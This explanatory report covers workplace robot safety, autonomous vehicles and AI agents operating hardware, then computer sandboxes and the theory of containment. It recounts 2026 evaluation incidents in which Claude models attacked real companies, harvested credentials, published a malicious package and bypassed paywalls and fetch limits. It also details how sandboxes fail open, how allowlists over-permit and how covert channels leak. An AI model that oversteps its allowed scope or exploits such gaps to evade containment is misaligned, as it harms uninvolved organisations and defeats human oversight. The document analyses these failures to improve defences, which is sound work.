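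*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the best count of later deaths. Layne searched the short narratives in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each match by hand. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 34 of them the robot was fixed in place, and in 32 a robot moving under its own power struck the victim.

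Layne does not count how many of these people were inside the hazard zone for maintenance, but his figures allow a lower bound. Of the 41 narratives, 24 mention maintenance on the robot and 32 describe contact with a robot under power. Since 24 + 32 − 41 = 15, at least 15 people died from contact with a moving robot while maintenance was going on. They must have been within its reach, whether or not it was fenced.

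The real number is probably higher, because the older narratives were short, and Layne treats his figures for maintenance as lower bounds. In the second half of the period, when the records had more detail, 16 of 22 deaths involved maintenance. Across the whole period, 17 narratives describe the type of maintenance, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are small, routine jobs for which a full lockout can seem like too much trouble.

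Only ten narratives mention a cell, cage or light curtain. Some of the other 31 victims may also have been at fenced robots, since whoever wrote the record may have left the fence out. The total of 41 is also uncertain. IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more over a shorter period. The counts differ partly because there is no agreed definition of a robot.

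*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured their operators. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The remaining 46% happened during operation, but mostly in abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly. Many of these jobs could equally be classed as maintenance.

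Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour and want risk assessments to pay more attention to operators' psychology. This seems to place too much responsibility on the worker. If a robot jams several times a shift and each proper shutdown stops the whole line, people will take shortcuts. Fixing the jams would probably prevent more injuries than assessing workers' personalities.

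*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of US robot injury records. It found 1,076 claims, 85% of them for medical care or at most a week off work. The robot was caged in 150 cases and uncaged in 336, and in 590 the reviewers couldn't tell. These counts don't show whether cages reduce injuries, because nobody knows how many of Ohio's robots had cages, so the injury rate can't be calculated for either group. A fifth of the claims were for strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting parts, which a cage doesn't prevent.

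The same paper classes three-quarters of the claims as involving "collaborative" work. That category includes ordinary applications like welding and material handling, and the records start in 2001, when robots built to share space with people were rare, so the figure is weak evidence that such robots are more dangerous than others.

Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but changes in factory employment could also have contributed. US deaths stayed roughly level at between one and two a year, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen a lot, although worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many robots American workers were near.

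Mobile robots can injure people wherever they move. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analyzes severe injuries that employers reported to the US workplace safety regulator, covering 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

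### Factories and mines without staff on site

Some manufacturers extend the cell to a whole building. In a "lights-out" factory, machines run through a night or a weekend with nobody on the production floor. The Japanese company FANUC, which uses robots to make robots, is the usual example. This works only for a narrow range of products, because parts must arrive in the right position and machines must detect their own faults. People still bring in materials, change tools and deal with breakdowns, usually on the day shift.

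Such a factory has very few people to injure, but anyone who does go in may be alone. Layne describes the first US robot death, in 1979, when a parts-retrieval arm at a car plant struck a worker. The robot kept working, and no one found him for 30 minutes. An unstaffed building therefore needs a way to track who is inside, and someone elsewhere who will respond if they don't come out.

A mine is a harder case because the machines travel. Driverless haul trucks have carried ore in Western Australia for well over a decade. A central system assigns each truck a route on a detailed map of the site, and staff supervise from a control room that may be hundreds of kilometres away. The trucks use laser and radar sensors to detect obstacles and stop for them.

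A loaded mining truck travelling at 50 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and slows by 2 metres per second every second (an invented but reasonable figure). Its sensors might not detect a person at that distance over a crest or around a bend, so the mine can't rely on braking alone and also has to control who is on the road.

The site has a boundary around the area where the trucks run in autonomous mode. Other vehicles enter through controlled points and carry equipment that reports their position to the central system, which can slow or reroute nearby trucks. Before people work on foot in part of the site, supervisors close that part to the trucks.

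A "driverless" mine usually still has people in it, driving graders, water carts and service vehicles on the same roads as the autonomous trucks. The operator protects them by knowing every vehicle on the site and training every driver. This is close to the arrangement the ICRC wants for many autonomous weapons. It also depends on accurate maps and working position transmitters, because an out-of-date map or a broken transmitter can put someone in front of a truck whose system has no information that they are there.

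### Driving within stated limits

Developers of driverless cars can't clear the roads of people, so they limit the conditions in which the cars drive. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. It covers fixed features, such as the area and the types of road, and changing ones, such as speed, weather, daylight and traffic. A robotaxi company might run its cars only on mapped streets in one city, at up to 70 km/h, by day or night, and keep them off the road in snow or dense fog.

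The car needs to detect when it is about to leave this domain. Location is easy to check because the software can compare the car's position with a map and reject any route that crosses the boundary. For weather, the software can combine forecasts with the car's own measurements, such as the range of its laser sensors in rain. It also checks the car's equipment, because a blocked camera can make an ordinary street too difficult to drive.

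Conditions that nobody wrote down are more of a problem. A car may have no way to detect that a street festival has begun or that the water ahead is too deep, so it can be outside the conditions its developers had in mind while all its checks come out normal. The rare cases in Brooks's long tail are therefore also gaps in the description of the domain.

What happens next depends on the level of automation. On the widely used scale from SAE International, an engineering association, a Level 3 system asks a person in the car to take over. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" without a driver's help, often by pulling over and stopping.

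Stopping is a much better fallback for a robot arm than for a car. A stopped arm is usually harmless, provided it does not drop what it is carrying, but a car may stop in a fast lane, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. The car therefore has to keep driving, in conditions it was not designed for, until it finds a safe place to stop.

Like a mine with autonomous trucks, a robotaxi's service area has a boundary, approved routes and remote staff, but only the mine's boundary controls who is near the vehicles. The robotaxi's boundary limits where the car goes, and may keep it away from motorways and mountain roads, but the streets inside are full of pedestrians and cyclists who have had no training and carry no transmitter. The robotaxi therefore has the bounded task that the confinement proposal requires, but not the human-free environment.

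Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues that cars are a poor model for regulating other AI-driven robots because streets have fixed traffic laws, predictable layouts and good maps. A kitchen or a hospital room has nothing equivalent. Streets are less orderly than he suggests, but he is right about the comparison, because an operational design domain is much easier to write for a taxi than for a household robot.

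### AI agents that operate equipment

Until recently, almost all the machines described here ran programs engineers had written for one purpose. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared way for AI agents to operate physical devices. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that MHS works with models from any company and builds on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting models to software. The first users are research laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

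The central part is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. It lets the computer operate each device through simple commands. A "read" command gets a value, such as the temperature of a heating block, and a "write" command sets one. An agent can send these commands one at a time, or put many of them into a script that runs faster than the model could respond.

The driver also produces a reference file for the agent, listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits will be enforced. Users supply much of this information by writing descriptions in ordinary language or answering questions from an agent that interviews them. This is convenient, since facts like the weight of a robot arm are often in a paper manual or in someone's head. But if the user forgets something, a limit may be wrong or missing.

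Anthropic's announcement gives little detail on how the limits work. The driver might reject any temperature above 95 degrees, or the limit might appear only in the reference file, like the written rule that the agent at PocketOS disregarded. The word "enforced" suggests that the driver rejects it, but Anthropic doesn't explain what enforces the limits or how often enforcement might fail, which are among the first things a safety engineer would ask about an interlock. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) adds that the announcement gives no details of authentication, role-based permissions, network isolation or audit logs.

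The early results are promising, though they come from Anthropic and its partners. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before, with an agent coordinating a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers. At the University of Washington, a PhD student set up an agent that monitors a DNA-copying reaction and stops it at the right moment. He also used MHS to connect an arm and a liquid handler so that they could pass plates without colliding.

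QuEra, a quantum computing company, gave an agent control over parts of a laser system that has to stay locked to a very precise frequency. The agent developed a controller that recovers a lost lock without human help 99.3% of the time. Whether that is enough for an unstaffed room depends on how often the lock is lost. If it were lost 20 times a day, somebody would still have to step in about once a week. A failed recovery in a laser mostly causes delay, but the same failure rate would be alarming in a machine that could hurt someone.

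When protein samples foamed and caused errors at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognise a physical failure rather than a software bug. Anthropic accepts that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. This is an obstacle to running a laboratory overnight with nobody there, because an agent that mistakes a physical failure for a bug could spend hours editing code while the samples spoil.

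Anthropic plans to develop safety evaluations with its partners during the preview and to publish findings when it makes the standard open source. So far, it has described partner results on speed, convenience and reliability in rooms where trained staff were presumably nearby, but no measurements of safety.

### When a general model replaces a fixed program

Engineers can watch a robot with a fixed program go through its whole cycle before production starts, and it will repeat that cycle in production. A robot controlled by a general model may act differently each time, depending on its instructions and what its cameras show. Much of the testing that factories rely on then loses its value, because a successful run is only a sample of what the robot might do.

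In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022) considered this problem for places like nuclear sites. They recommend defining an autonomous system's tasks clearly enough for engineers to verify its behaviour against them. They accept that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for low-level decisions, such as classifying an image, but consider strong verification essential for high-level choices about what the system does. But when a language model plans a robot's work, nobody can verify those high-level choices.

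One of Anthropic's own examples shows a partial remedy. Claude learned to align a laser by making an adjustment, looking at the beam through a camera and trying again, and then wrote a script that performs the alignment without further reasoning. People can read, test and approve such a script much as they would any other program. The general model is involved only while it works out the method, when an expert can be watching, and the fixed program then runs unattended. This won't suit tasks where every case is different, but much factory and laboratory work is repetitive.

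Barez and his colleagues tested AI-controlled robots and found that the safeguards in the underlying models did not reliably prevent hazardous actions. He concludes that a robot's safety should not depend on the AI being right. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails.

He also claims that you can't build a cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time, which is true enough for a home robot that wanders between rooms but seems wrong for an arm bolted to the floor. The arm's length and its stopping time at a given speed don't depend on the software that controls it, so a fence that covers its full reach works as well for a general model as for a fixed program. This requires that the interlock, the brakes and any speed limit operate independently of the model, and that the model cannot change their settings.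 If engineers made the cell smaller because they expected the arm to stay on its programmed path, they would have to measure the cell again for a general model.

But the fence confines only the arm. An agent that operates a laboratory through MHS also has a computer, and perhaps a network connection. Even if the room is locked, the agent might change the settings of an instrument in another building where people are working, or alter records that someone will use to choose a patient's dose.

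## Computer environments cut off from live systems

A locked laboratory can't stop commands that leave over a network. The nearest equivalent for an agent's actions on computers is a sandbox. It consists of several controls, often set up by different people, and one can be missing while the rest work normally.

### The parts of a sandbox

Suppose a hotel-booking company wants an agent to fix a bug in its refund code. The agent has to change the code, run it and check the result, but no real money should move.

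The company first needs a separate place to run the agent's code. A virtual machine behaves like a whole computer with its own operating system. A container is lighter and shares the core of the operating system with other programs on the same machine. Either should stop the agent's code from interfering with those programs or crashing the booking site, but a flaw in the isolating software or a setting added for convenience can defeat this protection. GitLab, which makes a platform where software teams store and test code, runs agents in a sandbox based on software from Anthropic. GitLab's manual page *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes an option, off by default, that opens all the local channels through which programs on the host machine communicate. If a program at the other end of a channel has wide powers and acts on whatever it receives, the agent can use those powers.

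File limits determine what the agent can read and change. GitLab's sandbox lets an agent write only in its working folder and a temporary folder, and stops it from reading the keys used to log in to other machines. It also protects the folder that holds the sandbox's own settings. These limits can fail when a trusted program later acts on what the agent wrote. If the booking company's build system automatically runs any code in the working folder and has access to live systems, the agent's code can reach those systems from outside the sandbox. GitLab also warns in its security guidance that anyone who can edit a particular GitLab configuration file can influence commands that later run with a colleague's credentials. A person should review an agent's changes to such files before another program uses them.

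With a network allowlist, the agent can contact only the listed addresses. By default, GitLab allows only the host machine, the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs the agent. Customers can add a recommended set of more than 100 addresses, mostly sources of software packages and tools, but GitLab warns that these could also be used to get data out.

An allowlist can permit too much even when it contains only the addresses its author intended. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports advice from Anthropic's documentation that permission to connect to a destination covers more than the operation the company expects the agent to perform there. An agent that can reach a shared service may also be able to reach whatever else is connected to it. InfoQ (2026) notes in an article about GitLab that an agent doesn't need unrestricted network access if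 it can find an unintended path through an approved service.

It is safest to keep live credentials out of the sandbox. If the agent has to log in to a test payment system, the company can give it a dummy password that works nowhere else. If it needs a real service, a program outside the sandbox can hold the key and add it to approved requests. A single live key within the agent's reach defeats these precautions. At PocketOS, a token available during a staging job could be used to access the live database. GitLab limits the credentials inside its sandbox to those the agent needs for its work, but the setup script runs outside the sandbox, where the user's live access tokens are present.

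A simulated service replaces a live one that the agent would otherwise contact. For example, a simulated payment processor records refunds without paying them. The simulation prevents real effects only as long as the agent keeps using it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when its target is offline. Search Engine Journal reports that a research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

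Logging lets people find out what happened but prevents nothing by itself. A monitor that reads the log in real time can stop a run. After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic built a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious) that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Logs are useless if nobody reads them or if the fault that disables a safeguard also disables its log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off both a content filter and its logging for about 11 months on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers.

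Finally, the company can reset the sandbox after each job by deleting it and starting the next job from a clean copy. This removes altered settings, leftover files and any credentials the agent picked up. But a shared folder or cache that survives the reset can carry all of these into the next job. A reset also doesn't affect anything that has already left the sandbox, such as an email or a published file.

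### When the sandbox cannot start

A control fails open if the activity it protects continues when the control stops working, and fails closed if the activity stops too. The interlock on a robot cell should fail closed, so that a broken gate switch leaves the robot unable to move.

By default, GitLab runs an agent's job even when it can't create a sandbox. When the job starts, the machine checks for the sandbox software and the privileges needed to create a sandbox. If either is missing, the job runs without one. GitLab's network rules, including any allowlist an administrator has written, then don't apply, and the agent can reach any address the machine can reach. A warning appears in the job's log, but it may go unread if the job succeeds.

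GitLab's reason is that jobs should keep running even when the sandbox is unavailable. But its *Security threats in agentic systems* contrasts sandboxed jobs with ways of running an agent that rely mainly on a person approving its actions. A job designed for a sandbox may therefore have neither protection when the sandbox doesn't start.

GitLab now offers a setting that makes the job fail instead. The owner of a group of projects can turn it on for all of them, and individual projects can't switch it off. But GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image or setup script, because the check looks for a command with a particular name and these projects control which program runs under that name. GitLab also recommends a firewall around the machines that run the jobs. This seems the better safeguard, since it still works if the sandbox fails.

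Another part of the same product fails closed on errors. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools if a persistent error prevents the system from working out which ones it may use. But a tool is allowed by default if no administrator has written a rule for it, so this safeguard doesn't protect against missing rules.

Strict isolation can also stop useful work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June 2026 fault in which a change to the default configuration required a type of connection that the sandbox's network proxy didn't support. Projects with the default setup couldn't start agent jobs until GitLab released a fix. Affected users might well be tempted to run agents without a sandbox.

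Still, a coding job that doesn't start usually causes only a delay, unlike a driverless car that stops in traffic, so failing closed is the better default when nobody is watching the agent.

### Six runs with an open connection

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic found the first signs two days later and stopped those tests.

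Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which the company thought its model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's live systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so three organisations were affected in total.

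Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, built the environments. In its prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but didn't limit where it could search for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew.

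The four runs against one organisation used Claude Opus 4.7. The model had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name matched the web address of a real company. It found the real company and attacked it instead, obtaining credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

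In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems, though it hadn't chosen the company as a target. The scanner was a trusted program acting on an agent's output, and its owner had nothing to do with the test.

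In the last run, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the application's cloud account as unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

The models did not have to break out of their environment to do any of this, because the connection was already open. They also lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its released models, since the tests were meant to measure the models' underlying abilities. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the OpenAI case was similar in this respect. Removing those safeguards is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it makes safety depend more on isolating the test environment, and nobody at Anthropic had confirmed that the environment was isolated.

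Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a working internet connection, so this rate isn't the chance that a model with internet access will attack a real company. Spot checks are a poor way to find incidents this rare. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

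In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs and meant that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

### A false description of the environment

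The statement that there was no internet access described how the enclosure was supposed to work but didn't enforce it, and it became false when the enclosure failed. To a model that accepted the statement, the best explanation for a real website was that it was part of the simulation. Cybersecurity tests often include realistic companies and servers, so even a convincing target wasn't clear evidence that the site was real.

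People can make the same mistake. If a manager tells a new security tester that every machine on a network is a dummy, the tester may attack a real one in good faith. The manager would deserve most of the blame, at least until the tester had good reason to doubt the briefing. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 did have good reason to doubt its own. The model had to open accounts with real services to publish its package, and a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

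Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, and finding that connection gives the model no reason to think the systems it reaches are fake. Anthropic also wants each prompt to list the targets and actions in scope, which would have helped in the case of the fictional company that shared a real company's name.

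The wrong description probably doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental opening does not explain that incident.

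### The October cutoff

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having already done so for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the further cases that prompted this change. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

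Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents, and says those it has found so far had minimal real-world effects. Some involved government websites. A follow-up in The Business Times, *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026), reported that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get total voter counts but had not accessed the state's voter registration system.

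These cases show a different weakness from the one in July. Public tests of web search normally run on the live internet, so a model can cause harm in an environment that is set up as its operators intended. Search Engine Journal notes that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

The cutoff is to last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch behaviour of this kind. As reported, the condition sets no date or acceptable error rate, and Anthropic itself decides when it has been met. The company tested its new measures against the reported cases, and they blocked every one. But Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the measures may do less well against new behaviour.

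By late November 2026, no public sign had appeared that Anthropic had restored access, though it could have done so without an announcement. The cutoff applies only to evaluations, so it doesn't cover ordinary use of Mythos 5 inside the company, which is how a researcher encountered one of the cases. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

### Realism against isolation

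Closing an environment makes some abilities hard to test. Nobody can fully measure how well a model researches current events without giving it current information. Since October, Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and taken others offline. An offline test can use saved copies of web pages, which lets every model see the same material. But saved pages can't be used to test how a model deals with a site that changes or responds to what the model submits. Offline scores may also be hard to compare with those of developers who still use the live web.

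Software companies face a similar trade-off. Upsun points out that an agent on a laptop can change code and run small tests, but can't check a database change against production-scale data or test a new caching rule with the real configuration. Upsun has a commercial reason to stress this, since it was arguing for cloud sandboxes on its own developer site, but the limitation is real. A database change that takes a second on 100 test bookings might block a table for hours on 50 million.

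The booking company could copy its whole live database into the sandbox. This would protect the original from damage, but a leak of the copy would expose the same names and card details and harm the same customers. The company could instead replace the personal details with invented ones and keep the size and structure of the data. Some faults would then be harder to find, because they come from unusual entries that real people typed.

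Realism also affects the model's behaviour. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in an obviously artificial sandbox may not match what they would do outside it. But a very convincing simulation makes it harder for a model to notice that it has accidentally reached a real system. Anthropic had the first problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, and did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

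Operators can avoid part of this trade-off by making the sandbox as lifelike as the test requires, as long as controls outside the model block every real destination and the prompt names the machines in scope. This doesn't help when the test depends on something nobody can copy, such as today's web or the reactions of live users. When an outside evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. If they can't, the safer choice is to leave that ability untested.

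### Checking before a run

Sandboxes seem to be misconfigured more often than they are broken. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations that used its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to harm outside the sandbox. These errors are often easy to detect if someone checks for them before the run.

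For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now recommends that the sandbox allow only one outside connection by default, to the model, and that the key for this connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a guide on Google's developer forum, gives an example of such a check, in which a small program takes the agent's place. The program should be able to run an ordinary calculation and connect to a public website, since that design allows internet access, but its request for the machine's cloud credentials should fail. It also looks for signs that the isolation software is running.

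In a sealed environment, the website test should fail instead. The expected successes are still important, because if everything fails, the program itself may be broken. A fuller check could go like this:

1. The operator lists every address, folder and credential the agent should be able to use.
2. The operator starts a test program exactly as the harness will start the agent, with the same software image and user account. The program tries everything on the list and a range of things that aren't on it.
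3. The operator compares the results with the log of a firewall outside the sandbox. If a connection failed but the firewall has no record of it, something else may have blocked it, and the firewall itself remains untested.
4. The operator confirms that the simulated services respond and that the agent can complete its task without leaving the sandbox.
5. If any result is unexpected, the run doesn't start.

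The second step matters because of faults like GitLab's fallback. Two projects can have the same written network rules but run under different conditions if one uses an image without the sandbox software. A test program would reveal this difference, but reading the rules would not.

Anthropic also recommends having the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It can uncover flaws that a fixed list of checks would miss. Finding no flaws is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because the model may not have tried hard enough and a later model may be more capable.

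Somebody also has to be responsible for checking that the environment is offline. Until Anthropic's review in July, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online. One attempt to load a public web page from inside the environment before the first run would probably have revealed the connection.

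## What containment cannot guarantee in principle

A check before a run can reveal an open connection or a stray password, but some limits would remain even in a correctly configured sandbox. Programs that share a computer can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan. No procedure can correctly judge every program in advance. An agent's output also has to leave the sandbox before anyone benefits from it. Researchers have used each of these facts to argue that containment can't be complete. For today's agents, the need to release outputs probably matters most.

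### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program needs the data to do its job, but its author shouldn't get a copy. Lampson called a program confined if, while running, it can't pass information to any program except its caller.

The definition has to hold for any program, including one written to steal data. It doesn't require the program to keep working, so a program that depends on a forbidden connection may stop.

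Under Lampson's rule, a program is confined if it keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program. He thought this quite impractical, because even a simple program relies on the operating system, which he called the supervisor, to read its files and give it processor time. The supervisor can't be confined in the same way, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help another program leak it.

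Trust in confinement is hard to justify because two programs on one machine share its processor, memory and disks. One program's activity can affect how the other runs, and any such effect could in principle carry information. Lampson called routes that nobody intended for communication "covert channels", and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

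According to lecture slides from Portland State University (2007), covert channels stem from resource sharing, so more efficient sharing brings a greater risk. The slides also quote a 1975 paper by Lipner, who thought that closing these channels would impose an "unreasonable performance penalty". A company can avoid much of the sharing by giving each agent its own machine, but it then loses much of the saving that makes cloud computing cheap.

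Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. If a company could guarantee that no more than one bit per second got out, a 100-gigabyte file, which might hold an entire AI model, would take about 25,000 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. A limit low enough to protect large files very well therefore hardly protects short secrets, which is another reason to keep live credentials out of a sandbox.

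Lampson was writing about secrecy, but a perfectly confined program can still do its job badly. He saw no general technical solution to that short of certifying the program. He noted that bad results at least leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually doesn't. That evidence is of limited help with an agent's work, because it may appear only after people have relied on the results.

### Why no program can judge all the others

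Certifying programs one at a time is slow, so a program that did it automatically would help. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no such program could work for a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more intelligent than the brightest people. The paper calls a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and allows it to act otherwise. Containment in this sense depends on predicting what a program will do, and has little to do with physical or network isolation.

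The proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the problem of detecting harm:

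1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and its input, the checker always finishes, and it correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then performs a harmful act.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to the harmful act. If T runs forever, the new program never gets that far.
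4. Give the new program to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
5. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there can be no such checker.

For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. T would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so the checker would have to settle the conjecture to judge the new program.

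"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" then assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so a checker for that machine would have to handle all of these cases. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, that the theorem will be just a theoretical exercise if nobody builds even human-level AI. This understates the theorem's reach, since the same proof already rules out a perfect checker for the ordinary scripts that coding agents write.

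A few weeks after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response accepts the proof, which it traces to a 1953 result by Henry Gordon Rice, but denies that it makes AI safety impossible. Engineers need to judge particular programs, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

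An example from Alfonseca and colleagues has since come to support this reply. A "busy beaver" is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible, for its size, before stopping. In 2021 nobody knew whether the best known five-state program, discovered in 1989, was a busy beaver, because nobody had worked out whether a few dozen others would ever stop. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that it was. So people could settle the question for these particular programs, but it took 35 years even though each program would fit on a postcard.

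CSER also argues that engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This doesn't suit a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. The harness can stop every program after an hour so that none runs forever, but that doesn't show whether a program will do harm within the hour. The proof treats harm as a single labelled operation, but harmful operations aren't labelled in practice, and the command that deletes a customer's bookings may look just like the one that deletes a test file. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice.

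### The price of refusing when in doubt

A checker can be safe without being perfect. It can approve a program only if it finds a proof, within a fixed time, that the program is harmless, and refuse everything else. If its definition of harm is right and its proofs are sound, it never approves a harmful program. It would refuse the Goldbach program unless it could prove the conjecture. Such a checker doesn't meet the second half of the paper's definition of containment, which requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action.

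Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That seems too strong for a checker that refuses by default, though the theorem does guarantee that such a checker must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only a finite number, someone could add them to a list of exceptions and have a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out.

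We can't tell from the theorem how many of those refusals anyone would notice. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 scripts in a week, and 10 of them would do damage. The checker proves 600 harmless and refuses the other 400, which include all 10 harmful scripts and 390 harmless ones, about 39% of all the harmless scripts. If the company sends the refused scripts to a human reviewer, the reviewer will find only one harmful script in every 40. After approving dozens in a row, the reviewer may well start approving them out of habit, and the company then no longer has a guarantee that harmful scripts are blocked.

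In the 2016 version of their paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible, which they later narrowed to "total" containment. In the 2021 version, they also concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. This is still slightly too pessimistic, because a cautious checker can limit its errors to refusing harmless programs and never approve a harmful one.

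The best counterargument is that formal verification, which means proving that a program has the properties its designers want, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine that takes in the state of the world to help with epidemics or poverty can't be so restricted. This is probably true of the machine itself, but engineers can instead verify a simpler program that stands between the machine and the world, such as one that passes on one of eight fixed messages and discards everything else.

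### Results have to leave the enclosure

Lampson's definition allows a confined program to pass information to its caller. It has to, because a program whose results nobody sees is useless. With an AI system, this permitted route may be the most dangerous one, because people who use the results carry the system's influence outside the enclosure.

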